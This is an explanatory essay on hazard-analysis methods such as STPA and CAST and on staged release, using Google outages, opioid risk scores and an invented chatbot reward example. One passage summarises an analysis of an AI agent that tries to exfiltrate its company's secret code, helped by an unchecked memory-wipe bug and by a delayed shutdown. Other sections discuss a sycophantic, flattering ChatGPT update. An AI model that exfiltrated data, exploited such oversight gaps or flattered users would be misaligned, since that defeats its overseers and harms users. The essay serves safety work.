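| People responsible for the service | Keep the service running | Stop a planned cut | Their idea of whether a harmful cut is planned | None |

An arrow in the diagram shows only that someone can send a command or a piece of feedback. The command or feedback may arrive late, be wrong or have no effect, and analysts look for such cases in the later steps. But the diagram alone can reveal a fault, such as a controller that has to make a decision without the information it needs.

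#### Unsafe control actions

Analysts then take each command and ask when it would lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities:

- The controller does not give a command that the system needs.
- The controller gives a command that is wrong in the circumstances.
- The controller gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops a continuing action too soon or keeps it up too long.

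Engineers would not build in a command that was unsafe in all circumstances, so the description of an unsafe control action always includes its context. For example, an aircraft has to brake on landing, but braking during takeoff can cause a crash. For the rightsizer, one unsafe control action is lowering a quota when the service needs more than the new quota allows. Reversing this gives the safety requirement that the rightsizer must not lower a quota below what the service currently needs.

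Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe action even when the system has a safeguard against it, since the safeguard may not work. Google's safeguard was to delay the rightsizer's cuts by several weeks so that someone could object. An analyst who trusted the delay might have left the mistaken cut off the list.

#### Loss scenarios

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about, and how a safe command could still lead to harm. For the rightsizer, Falzone and Treynor Sloss list four kinds of scenario. The rightsizer may behave wrongly, for instance by treating a quiet holiday week as typical. It may get incorrect feedback about a service's usage, or no feedback. It may send a command, such as an order to restore a quota, that never reaches the quota system. Or the quota system may misbehave, perhaps by applying a cut to the wrong service.

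The weak point was that the rightsizer could receive wrong feedback about use. Several programs collected the data, and complicated rules combined it into one figure. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would reliably cut the quota to match it. For example, if a service uses 800 processors and the rightsizer allows 25 per cent more than current use, the correct quota is 1,000. If the collectors report only 200, the rightsizer sets a quota of 250. An engineer who tested the rule with an input of 200 would expect 250, so the test would pass.

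Engineers who examined only the adjustment algorithm would have missed the problem. Google's engineers had worked hard to make the algorithm produce the right cut from a given figure, but they understood less well where the figure came from. A stricter reliability target for the rightsizer would not have helped either, because it was already doing what its designers intended. The analysis suggested improvements to other parts of the system, some of which had seemed unrelated.

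In the 2021 incident, the rightsizer received a wrong usage figure for the critical service and scheduled a large cut. The cut was pending for several weeks, but the system did not send anyone a notification. The people who could have stopped the cut had the goal and the power to act, but did not know it was pending. Extending the delay to six months would not have helped, but notifying the right person might have prevented the outage.

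Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not make clear whether Google's engineers analysed the rightsizer before or after the outage. If they analysed it afterwards, they knew where to look, and the case illustrates the method without showing that it would have found the problem in time. The article also reports that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took weeks of an engineer's time each and found hundreds of scenarios, but it does not estimate how many would have caused an outage.

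Finding scenarios has traditionally been the least systematic step. Thomas (2025) offers a stricter procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. Analysts fix a controller's inputs and outputs, then ask what could connect the two. For the Mars Polar Lander, they would assume that the touchdown signal correctly shows that the craft is in the air and that the computer shuts down the engines anyway. This combination suggests a requirement that the software must not shut down the engines without an active landing signal. The real software lacked that requirement, and a failure-based safety assessment had missed the gap. Thomas (2024) acknowledges in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* that the stricter procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach.

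### An invented example: rewarding a chatbot for bringing users back

The same steps work for a change to an AI assistant. In this invented example, a company wants its chatbot to be more useful, so its engineers propose a new reward signal. Answers will score higher in training if users who receive similar answers tend to return the next day. The change takes little engineering effort, and the signal measures exactly what the engineers intend.

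The company's analysts define the losses as death or injury, and serious damage to a user's relationships, work or finances. They name two hazards: the assistant encourages users to do things that endanger them, and users come to rely on the assistant in place of people or treatment they need. The analysts leave the reward signal out of both definitions, which means the analysis can also identify other causes.

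The control structure includes everyone whose decisions affect these hazards.

| Who decides | What they can do | What they observe | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch committee | Release, delay or withdraw an update | Evaluations and a two-week A/B test | Harm that takes months to develop |
| Training team | Choose reward signals and their weights | Reward scores, including next-day returns | Why users return |
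| Graders, who rate sample answers for use in training | Raise or lower the scores of answers | One answer at a time | What the user did afterwards |
| Users | Ask questions, and follow the advice or not | The assistant's answers | What a more candid answer would have said |

Nobody in this structure observes delayed harm. The reward signal counts a woman's return as a success whether she came back because the assistant solved her problem or because she has stopped talking to her friends. If the A/B test also measures next-day returns, it will favour the same behaviour that the training rewarded. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update may have had this problem with users' ratings.

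The analysts therefore add a feedback path. The company will survey a sample of consenting users, some with the new version and some with the old, about their friendships, sleep and other sources of support. It will do this once a month for three months and send the results directly to the launch committee. The analysts then look for unsafe control actions, and the table gives one of each type.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Safety requirement |
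|---|---|---|
| Missing | The launch committee does not withdraw the update when it is making users isolated | The committee must withdraw the update if isolation exceeds a limit set before release |
| Wrong in the circumstances | The training team rewards next-day returns in conversations with users in distress | The training team must exclude conversations that show signs of distress from this reward |
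| Badly timed | The committee releases the update to everyone before delayed harm has had time to appear | The committee must not approve full release until the three-month follow-up is complete |
| Stopped too soon | Graders stop checking for dependence after the launch, while training with the new reward continues | Graders must keep checking for as long as the company trains models with this reward |

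The requirements are specific enough to check whether the company meets them. But the analysis does not determine where to set the limit for isolation, or how many users the follow-up needs to detect it. The three-month wait can also be dangerous if the current version gives harmful answers and the update corrects them. Releasing the update late would then be an unsafe control action too, so the company would need a faster process for urgent repairs.

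Scenarios describe how the company could break its own requirements. For example, the committee might have accurate figures showing that users are becoming isolated and still fail to withdraw the update, because its members are judged on growth and nobody has the authority to overrule them.

The figures could also be wrong. Suppose the follow-up includes 1,000 users with the new version, and 20 of them become seriously isolated. If half of those 20 answer the final survey, along with 90 per cent of the others, the company gets 892 replies, of which 10 report isolation. That is 1.1 per cent, although the true rate is 2 per cent. If the limit is 1.5 per cent, the committee would keep a version it should have withdrawn. The analysts can add a requirement that the company contact a sample of users who stopped answering.

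A correct decision may also fail to take effect. The committee might order a withdrawal while another company's app continues to use the new model. Or the company might restore the old model everywhere, but some of the harm could remain. Users who have lost touch with their friends will need time to rebuild those friendships, and the new model's answers may already be in the training data for the next one, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. The company would need a plan for repairing such effects as well as a way to restore the old model.

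In most of these scenarios, no component fails, but STPA gives analysts a reason to ask what information each controller lacks. However, a team that listed only injuries and outages as losses could complete every step without finding the problem of isolation.

### CAST and the misnamed cities

CAST begins with the control structure as it was when the loss occurred. For each controller, analysts ask what it did, what the people involved believed, and what made their decisions seem reasonable at the time. They then look for influences that weakened several controls at once.

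*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025) applies CAST to an incident in which Google Maps showed wrong city names in six American states. Google had imported a US Census Bureau dataset that, for the first time, included information on cities. Users noticed that the word "balance" had appeared next to some names, a label that makes sense in a table of statistics but not on a map. The bureau uses it for the part of a merged city and county that does not belong to another, smaller town.

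Google's ordinary postmortem found two root causes: inadequate evaluation tools and a poor choice of states to check. City names were wrong in six states and correct in the other 44, so a random check of five states would have had a 51 per cent chance of missing all six. But the evaluation also had no check for misnamed cities, so a better sample might not have been enough. The postmortem led to a plan to improve the tools and the evaluation. The postmortem also noted that attempts to fix the names had conflicted with each other, but the plan did not address this.

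The CAST analysis examined why sensible people had let the data through. The program managers, who set the policies for importing data, assumed that the bureau produced its data the same way for every state. The evaluation results looked fine, and the managers did not know that the default checks were unsuitable for this type of data. Earlier postmortems had given them only cursory feedback about imports that had not met the policies, so they had little reason to make the policies stricter.

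The analysis also showed why the fixes conflicted. The engineers could restore the old data automatically, but they thought this might be slow and that program managers could correct the names quickly by hand. Teams had changed over the years, and it was no longer clear who was responsible for what. The manual corrections then interfered with the automatic ones and delayed the repair.

Barroso traces these problems to a change in the environment. Datasets had grown, and evaluation, tools and incident response had become inadequate for them. This could have happened without any single import being a large step. The CAST plan therefore covered incident response as well as tools and evaluation. Without a plan for incident response, the next bad import could have led to the same confusion over repairs.

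Barroso concludes that Google learned far more from CAST than from the postmortem. However, he is an experienced user of the method, and his comparison covers only one incident and does not measure how much safer each plan made the product. CAST also had the advantage of coming second, when the technical causes were already known. A good postmortem team might have asked the same questions about beliefs and responsibilities, but the usual form did not prompt it to. In *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, a later talk on the same case, Barroso (2026) says that Google had used CAST on major incidents for three years by March 2026.

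### What FRAM and AcciMap model

Analysts use STPA to identify unsafe actions, but it focuses less on how ordinary work varies from day to day. The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to describe this variation. Analysts list the functions that people and machines perform, and describe each by its input, its output, the conditions it needs to start, the resources it uses, what controls it, and the time available. They then examine how each function varies in normal work and how these variations could reinforce each other.

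Before a holiday, graders at the chatbot company might work faster, the training team might review fewer conversations, and the launch committee might hold a shorter meeting. Such adjustments are common and usually harmless, but together they could let a harmful update through without anyone breaking a rule. An STPA control structure would include the graders, the team and the committee, but would not show that they tend to be less thorough in the same week.

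AcciMap, introduced by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, shows how a particular accident happened. Analysts arrange decisions and events on levels, with government and regulators at the top, company managers and staff in the middle, and physical events at the bottom. They draw arrows from causes to effects. An STPA diagram can also include a government or a regulator, but its arrows show who can command or inform whom.

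If the chatbot harmed users, an AcciMap might show that a rival's launch led to a new growth target, then to a shorter follow-up, and finally to the release that caused the harm. Rasmussen believed that competition and workload gradually push organisations towards the edge of safe operation, through decisions that each seem reasonable to the people who make them. An AcciMap can show these pressures on one page, but analysts have to decide which causes to include, and two teams can draw quite different maps of the same accident.

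## Trials of hazard analysis on AI systems

Supporters of STPA claim that it helps analysts find dangers that part-by-part methods such as FMEA would miss. The best test would be to assign each method to similar teams and compare what they find. But much of the evidence about software and AI comes from analysts who applied only STPA, and often from people who use or teach it.

### Google's pilot

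Google ran a pilot study of STPA to make its services more reliable. Tim Falzone and John Thomas, a co-author of the STPA handbook, described it in *STPA at Google* (2021). According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, two engineers worked on the analysis part-time for five months. They found defects, and knowing about these from the start would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. If the engineers spent half their time on the project, it took five months of one person's work, which is a small effort for preventing four major incidents.

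But those incidents had already happened, so somebody had to judge in hindsight that Google would have acted on the warnings and fixed the defects in time. Companies don't always act on warnings. OpenAI, for example, released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. The number of incidents caught is also hard to interpret without knowing how many there were in total. If the services had five major incidents in the period, the analysis would have caught nearly all of them, but if they had 40, it might have missed most.

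Google later reported hundreds of scenarios from analyses that each took some engineer-weeks, but this result is hard to check for a different reason. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write in their USENIX article that Google dealt with the scenarios through quick fixes and planned engineering work before they led to an outage. Preventing outages is the purpose of the method, but once engineers have fixed a fault, nobody can observe whether it would have caused one. Google could learn more by counting how many of any scenarios it decides not to fix lead to an incident over the next few years.

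Google reported both results itself, and it works closely with the method's developers. Slides by Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, show that Thomas was still teaching STPA with Google staff in March 2026. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a company that tried the method and found nothing would have had less reason to publish.

### Opioid risk scores

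Many American doctors and pharmacists have to consult a machine-learning score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. In an informal search, Jatho and colleagues found such scores in the monitoring programmes of 27 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses also required their pharmacists to use one. Many of these states and businesses bought the same tool from one company, so a flaw in it could affect patients across the country.

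Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to this system with a team of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to the software or its data and worked from user manuals, training documents, pharmacy procedures, laws and published research that had rebuilt similar models.

The programmes' stated goals were to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses, but the team concluded that the score actually targeted drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. Reducing diversion does not necessarily save lives. For example, a patient in severe pain whom a doctor turns away may buy a more dangerous drug on the street. The system also rates doctors on the patients they treat, so a doctor may refuse the most effective treatment to protect that rating. The patient can then end up in greater danger even when the software works as intended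 and the doctor follows the rules.

This is a plausible hazard, but the evidence that it has caused deaths is weak. Jatho and colleagues point out that diversion and opioid prescribing fell as every state adopted a monitoring programme, while the overall rate of overdose deaths rose. These national trends cannot show that one caused the other, because much else changed in those years, including the supply of illegal drugs. They also cover monitoring programmes in general, and only about half of the states used the scores. A better test would compare deaths in states that introduced the scores at different times.

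Even the claim that the score targets diversion is inferred from documents. The state manuals describe some of the score's key variables as predictive of accidental overdose deaths, so diversion may not have been its makers' only target.

The team also pointed out the score's errors, using earlier research by Angela Kilby on a model built from similar data. In that research, only 11 per cent of the patients rated in the riskiest 1 per cent needed help, and they made up 37 per cent of all patients who did. Among a million patients, the model would flag 10,000, including 8,900 who did not need help, and miss about 1,900 who did.

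Researchers already knew about the gap between goal and target. Jatho and colleagues argue that using STPA exposed it in the first steps of the analysis, whereas earlier researchers had found it only after a great deal of work. But the team had read the earlier research, so they may have recognised the problem rather than discovered it. They did not apply FMEA to the same system, and an FMEA team that had read the same papers might have listed "reduces diversion but not deaths" as a failure.

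Their second analysis, of facial recognition in criminal investigations, has the same limitation. The researchers identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, such as a development team's failure to define measures of social harm. They also calculated that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would misidentify 5,400 people if the police used it on New York City's 5.4 million adults. They acknowledge that such failures are well known, and claim only that STPA offers a repeatable way to find them before release.

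### First impressions of 30 practitioners

Rismani and colleagues asked people in industry whether they would use such methods. In the summer of 2022 they interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies, all of whom worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained FMEA and STPA for about five minutes each and discussed each for ten, alternating the order between interviews. Participants talked about how they might apply the methods to a system they knew, but nobody carried out an analysis, and the interviews were too short to discuss STPA's last step properly.

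Participants thought both methods would bring structure to work that was often improvised. They liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose, and that it lists four ways a command can be unsafe. Some doubted that arrows for commands and feedback could represent social relations accurately. With either method, participants expected the model itself to be hard to break down, because a large model has no clear internal boundaries between functions.

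The interviewer had explained FMEA with a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique. Surgery involves patients, surgeons and nurses, while a tyre doesn't suggest any social setting, which may help explain why several participants thought FMEA neglected people. The study would have been fairer if it had used the same example for both.

The practitioners also expected resistance from their employers. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Many already knew a method like FMEA, but they wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it. Companies will struggle to get that evidence if each waits for another to try STPA first.

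Edgar Jatho and Joshua Kroll took part in both the interviews and the opioid study, so fewer separate groups have tested these ideas than one would expect from the number of papers.

### Applications to AI agents, and help from language models

Some participants asked how either method could work for a language model that people use for almost anything. One answer is to analyse a single use at a time. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards and examined one in detail, the risk that an AI agent running experiments inside an AI company might try to send the company's secret code to outsiders.

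In one of his scenarios, a bug prevents the agent's memory from being wiped between tasks as ordered, and nothing checks that the wipe has worked. The agent can then carry information from one task to the next while everyone believes it has started afresh. In another, staff detect an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down because urgent research depends on it. Testing the agent alone would not reveal the second problem, because the company's priorities cause it.

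Mylius compared his findings with an earlier outline of the safety argument for the same imagined system and found causes that the outline had not made explicit. But the outline was not meant to be complete, and he acknowledges that other systematic methods might have led to the same causes. He recommends a pilot at a real AI company in which one or two people analyse a single threat, record their hours and count the dangers that existing reviews had missed.

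He also cites case studies of narrower AI systems by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), who traced unsafe control actions to the scenarios that could cause them. Their guideline, PHASE (process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems), adapts STPA to AI. To find out whether PHASE makes the method easier to follow, researchers would have to give it to teams who had no part in writing it.

Language models might reduce the time people spend writing scenarios but add to the time they spend reading them. Mylius argues that STPA suits language models better than open-ended brainstorming does because it divides the analysis into small, well-defined tasks and records how each conclusion follows from the last. If a control structure has 40 commands, for example, a model can consider the four ways in which each could be unsafe and suggest three scenarios for each of the 160 combinations. A person who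 needs ten minutes to check a scenario would then spend 80 hours on the 480 suggestions.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), whom Mylius cites, studied proposals to use language models for safety arguments and advised treating them as experimental until research shows they are valid. Mylius expects newer models to become more reliable. Omissions are harder to detect than other errors because a reviewer sees only what is on the list. A second model may also miss them, since language models tend to make similar mistakes.

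### Comparisons with other methods

Engineers in the chemical industry often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They go through a plant part by part and ask what could make each flow, pressure or temperature depart from its intended value. Jamal, Arif and colleagues (2022) compared HAZOP with STPA in a blind study, which MIT lists among research on STPA. Two independent teams of qualified experts analysed the same real system, each using one of the methods. Neither team knew that flaws in the system had already caused a costly incident.

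The STPA team found dangerous behaviour by people and automation that the HAZOP team missed. The researchers judged that the STPA team's recommendations would have prevented the incident. Because the teams did not know the outcome, this is much better evidence than Google's four incidents. But the comparison covered only one system, with one team for each method. If the methods were equally good, the STPA team would still do better about half the time because of differences in skill between the teams. Thomas was also one of the researchers.

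In another project on MIT's list, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned STPA in seminars and workshops. Thomas and his colleagues at the commission reported in 2021 that participants found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But a second team usually finds something new, even with the same method. Suppose a design has 40 flaws and any competent team finds 60 per cent of them. The first team finds 24, and the second can expect to find about ten of the remaining 16. To show that STPA made the difference, the commission would have had to give the same designs to another new team that used a traditional method.

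Other work on the list predicts what a rival method would miss but does not try that method. Wataru Suzuki's 2025 thesis on partly automated Japanese high-speed trains describes dangers that can arise without any component failing. In one, a train is about to depart and nobody detects a passenger between the train and the platform doors. Suzuki suggests that failure-based methods might overlook such cases. But a team using FMEA could easily write down "does not detect a passenger", so the claim needs a test.

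The number of hazards found is a poor way to compare the methods, because they count different things. FMEA lists failures and STPA lists unsafe commands, and a more detailed diagram produces more of both. Thomas and France (2016) found 50 per cent more unsafe control actions in designs for highly automated parking than in less automated ones. This does not mean that the more automated car is more dangerous, as automation also reduced the effect of some drivers' mistakes.

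### Objections and replies

STPA produces no probabilities, so a company with hundreds of scenarios may not know where to start. Mylius replies that each unsafe action is linked to particular losses, so the company can begin with the losses it fears most. A thesis by Gregorian and Yoo (2021), also at MIT, ranks scenarios by how effective their safeguards are instead of guessing how likely the scenarios are. This works when safeguards differ, but it ranks two unguarded scenarios equally even if one occurs daily and the other once a century. A company that runs an AI assistant can sometimes do better by searching real conversations to estimate how often the dangerous circumstances arise.

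The work needed for a hazard analysis depends on the size of the system. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, about 50 hours of work between them. In 2023, Thomas, Leveson and colleagues analysed American laboratory data for the US Food and Drug Administration. They had to interview 50 people, and they identified hundreds of unsafe actions and scenarios.

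Learning the method takes time as well. The nuclear regulator's staff grasped the concepts, and experience with other methods did not hold them back. But *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that instructors found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, where participants struggled to choose the right level of detail. Google is also adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, according to The Prodcast's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. If the adapted version leaves out steps, its results will be weaker evidence about the original.

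The results also depend on who takes part in the analysis. Jatho and colleagues say this matters more than with conventional methods, and they found their sociologist's contribution valuable in both of their analyses. Practitioners in the interviews worried that mostly American teams would overlook harms elsewhere. The control structure helps a little, because it shows whose decisions matter and therefore whom to consult. It is less useful for identifying people who are affected by a system but control nothing in it, such as the patient's family.

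Nobody can prove that an analysis is complete. Analysts can check that they have considered every command in the diagram, but not that the diagram includes everything that matters. Two teams working separately can estimate how many hazards are missing. If each lists 20 hazards and 10 appear on both lists, each team found half of the other's hazards. If each also found half of all the hazards, the total is 40, and 10 remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to see, as some errors were for the students who wrote 27 versions of the same program.

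### A trial that would settle the matter

A fair trial would use past changes to AI assistants whose effects the developers know but have never published, since anyone in the field would recognise a published case such as the sycophantic version of ChatGPT. Researchers would give teams the documents that existed before each release and randomly assign each team to use STPA, FMEA or unstructured discussion. All teams would have equal training and time, and each would submit a short ranked list of dangers. Judges who did not know which method a team had used would decide whether its list included the harm that later occurred. The trial would also need changes that turned out to be harmless, to show how often each method would delay a good update.

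Suppose FMEA teams identify the harm in 30 per cent of cases and STPA teams in 60 per cent. With the same conventions as for an A/B test, the number of analyses for each method is

n = 2.8² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.3² ≈ 39

Having two teams apply each method to each of 20 harmful changes would be about enough, if the 40 results for each method can be treated as independent. At 50 hours each, the 120 analyses would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. At four weeks each, they would take nearly ten years. Analyzing the harmless changes would take more time. Several large developers could share the cost.

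Developers would also have to share their unpublished failures with the researchers, which may be the greater obstacle. The trial could only use harms that a developer had eventually noticed. To test whether STPA finds the slow harms that companies overlook, researchers would have to record the teams' predictions about new changes, then follow users for months or years after release.

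## Staged release, monitoring and legal duties to assess a change

A hazard analysis helps only with dangers that somebody thinks of in time. A company can allow for the ones it misses by releasing each change to a few people first, which limits the damage a mistake can do. Some laws require companies to assess certain changes before anyone receives them.

### The case for releasing in stages

Suppose an update to a service with 500 million users harms one user in 10,000 each week. Releasing it to 1 per cent of users at first cuts the number of people harmed in the first week from 50,000 to 500. To achieve the same reduction through better prediction, the company would have to stop 99 out of 100 such updates before release, and no published trial shows that any test or analysis can do that.

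Staging also works when nobody understands the fault. If crashes become more common among people with the new version, engineers can restore the old one and look for the cause afterwards.

Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running, attributes roughly 70 per cent of outages to changes in a live system, but gives no method for this estimate. The figure also doesn't measure the risk of a single change. If a company made 100,000 changes a year and had 100 outages, 70 of them caused by changes, only about one change in 1,400 would have caused an outage. The estimate is still a good reason to watch a service closely after each change. Google recommends automating gradual rollouts, fast detection of problems and safe rollback, which means returning to the previous version.

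An outage at Google shows the risk of skipping staged release. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a change to the configuration of YouTube's cache, which keeps frequently used data within quick reach. The engineers were "pretty sure" the change was harmless and sent it everywhere at once. It disabled YouTube for 13 minutes. Walcer and colleagues now advise engineers to try every change on a small part of the system first, however safe it looks.

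Google uses an error budget to decide how much risk to take. A service with a target of 99.99 per cent availability can be unavailable for about 13 minutes a quarter. Developers can make risky launches while some of that time remains, but once it is used up, they may have to stop releasing changes until the next quarter. An outage like YouTube's would use up the whole budget. Developers therefore have a reason to stage their launches, because a fault that reaches 1 per cent of users uses far less of it.

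The same budget would be much too large for injuries, since 0.01 per cent of 500 million users is 50,000 people. Falzone and Treynor Sloss similarly write in their USENIX article that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that Google's products can now cause losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, for which the budget has to be zero.

### Choosing the size and length of a stage

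The first stage has to be just large enough to reveal the harm. In the earlier calculation for an A/B test, a company needed about 235,000 users in each group to detect a rise in harm from 1 to 2 users in 10,000, assuming it learned of every case. The table shows the effect on a one-week stage if the company learns of fewer cases.

| Share of cases the company learns of | Users who need to get the new version | Share of 500 million users | Extra people harmed in the week |
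|---|---|---|---|
| All | 235,000 | 0.05% | 24 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.35 million | 0.5% | 235 |
| 1 in 100 | 23.5 million | 5% | 2,350 |

In each row the company detects the problem from about 24 extra recorded cases. If it records few of the cases that occur, more people are harmed before it has enough evidence. A company with good records can therefore start the release at far less than the customary 1 per cent.

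The users in the first stage should be a random sample. Employees and volunteers are easier to recruit, but they may include few children or people in crisis. Drawing a new sample for each change also prevents the same people from bearing the risk every time.

The length of a stage depends on how soon the harm becomes visible. Suppose the company moves from 1 per cent to 10 per cent after one week and to everyone after two, but the harm appears in its figures only at the end of the sixth week. By then the update has harmed 205,500 people: 500 in the first week, 5,000 in the second and 50,000 in each of the last four. If the company had stayed at 1 per cent for all six weeks, the update would have harmed 3,000.

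Long stages also delay repairs. Suppose an update for 500 million users repairs a fault that harms one user in 10,000 each week. For every week that only 1 per cent of users have the update, the old version harms 49,500 people. Slow releases can also cause faults. In March 2022, Google's engineers removed a field from a payments database after deleting every use of it from the code. But one part of the system received updates so slowly that the running version still needed the field, and customers could not complete their purchases. Walcer and colleagues conclude that frequent releases are safer, provided that engineers test them properly. A company can follow this advice and still watch for harm that appears slowly by keeping a small group on the old version for comparison.

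### Guardrail metrics, rollback and kill switches

At each stage, the company needs to know which results would make it stop the release. A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not make worse, even if the change achieves its main aim. For example, engineers who want people to watch more videos might limit the share of users still watching at three in the morning. If they set the limit before the release, they are less likely to loosen it because the other figures look good.

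Software can then withdraw the change automatically when a metric crosses its limit. This saves time but produces false alarms. If the software checks ten independent metrics, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will withdraw a harmless update 40 per cent of the time. Limits that are harder to cross would prevent most of these false alarms but, as in an A/B test, detecting a real problem would then require more users.

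Google wants software to do all the interpreting of monitoring data. Engineers should get an alert if they have to act at once and a ticket if they have to act within days. Everything else goes into logs that nobody reads without a reason. This works for crashes and slow responses, which software recognises easily. If an assistant starts to flatter people, the only sign is in its answers, which stay in the logs unless someone has built a detector for flattery. Google also asks for a postmortem after significant incidents that set off no alert, and considers these postmortems especially valuable because they probably reveal a gap in the monitoring.

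A kill switch lets engineers turn off a feature without waiting for a full return to the old version. Walcer and colleagues call it a "Big Red Button" and advise engineers to identify theirs before making any risky change. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer who had submitted a change unplugged their desktop computer before the change could spread.

Emergency measures can do damage too. During YouTube's cache outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky procedure for shedding traffic, which set off a chain of further failures without fixing the outage. Walcer and colleagues therefore want engineers to practise such measures in advance and keep their risk in proportion to the outage. A remedy must also not depend on the system that has failed. When a fault in February 2017 logged 350 million users out of their devices and services, Google's staff had been planning to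 coordinate the repair through Google's own chat and video services. According to Google, engineers who follow a written plan restore a service about three times as fast as those who improvise.

### Where staging fails

Stages and switches did not protect YouTube from the cache change, because the change never went through them. Some changes skip the stages because engineers regard them as routine, as CrowdStrike did with its pattern files. Others skip them because of internal politics. Google describes how operations teams add launch reviews to protect a service, and developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates". Developers also divide a product so that fewer of its features need a review. A strict rule for large changes can therefore lead people to describe more changes as small.

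Some changes are urgent. A file that describes a new cyberattack loses its value if it takes a week to arrive. But even a very short stage would catch a fault that crashes a machine immediately. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and waited ten minutes, only about 85,000 of them would have crashed.

Some failures happen without a release, so there is no new version to withdraw. In March 2020, a change in traffic triggered an undiscovered bug in a network device that Google used throughout its network, causing a substantial regional outage. Google avoided a total outage because other network routes could still carry the most important traffic. Protection against this kind of common-cause failure has to be built into the system beforehand.

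Other effects appear only when most users have the change. Suppose a navigation app starts to recommend a quiet street as a short cut. If 1 per cent of its users get the new version, 20 extra cars an hour use the street and everyone who takes it arrives sooner. After the full release, 2,000 cars an hour jam the street. The test result was accurate only while few drivers had the new version. Releasing the change in smaller steps helps, because the company can see the benefit shrink as the share of users rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The company also has to measure traffic on the street itself, because the delays affect drivers with either version and a comparison of the two groups can miss them, as with other interference between users in A/B tests.

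Rolling back a change restores the software but does not always undo its effects. The 2017 fault at Google caused 32,000 home routers to erase their settings, and users had to set them up again even after Google had repaired its own systems. Nor can a rollback recall private messages that an assistant has sent to strangers. Releasing a change to 1 per cent of users first reduces the number of victims a hundredfold but does not help the users who are still harmed, so a company also needs a way to prevent such actions, such as asking the user to confirm before the assistant sends a message.

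### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

The sycophantic version of ChatGPT went through an A/B test and a two-day rollout, but the resulting figures either looked good or came too late. In its review, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, reliability and tendency to deceive, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measures or testers' impressions, and even if an A/B test looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish the known limitations of each update.

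For some launches, OpenAI proposed an "alpha" phase in which interested users try a model early and comment on it. Written comments can reveal problems that ratings miss, but people who volunteer to test software may differ from the people a flattering assistant would harm most. OpenAI did not promise to slow the rollout itself.

Later evidence on whether the new process works is mixed. When OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna less flattering in October 2026, it disclosed that the update had also made the model less accurate, in keeping with its promise about limitations. But emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common in ChatGPT's answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI may have missed this or judged it acceptable. Outsiders could judge the process better if OpenAI published how many launches it had blocked because of a model's behaviour and how many approved updates it later had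 to withdraw.

### How regulators watch for rare harm from medicines

Medicine has a much older system for finding harm after release. Trials before approval often include a few thousand patients. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction, the rule of three implies that it could still affect one patient in 1,000. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, several governments began to collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, and later from patients. These are called spontaneous reports because nobody searches for the cases.

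Spontaneous reports can reveal a reaction that nobody expected, but they can't show how common it is, because regulators don't know how many cases went unreported and the reports don't include patients who took the drug without trouble. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting in 2006 and found that a median of 94 per cent of adverse reactions went unreported. At that rate, 60 reports would stand for 1,000 cases. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, so 60 reports could stand for anywhere from about 330 to 3,000 cases.

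Analysts partly avoid the problem by comparing reports with each other. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

(40 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 4

so liver failure makes up four times the usual share of this drug's reports. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk. Doctors may have read about the danger in a newspaper and started to report it more often. And if the drug also produced hundreds of reports of headaches, the share for liver failure would fall although the drug was just as dangerous.

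The method works best for illnesses that are otherwise rare. It is much weaker for heart attacks, because many older patients have them anyway and few doctors would suspect a painkiller. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the arthritis drug rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999. In a trial published the following year, 0.4 per cent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent on an older painkiller, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. Without a placebo group, the trial could not rule this out.

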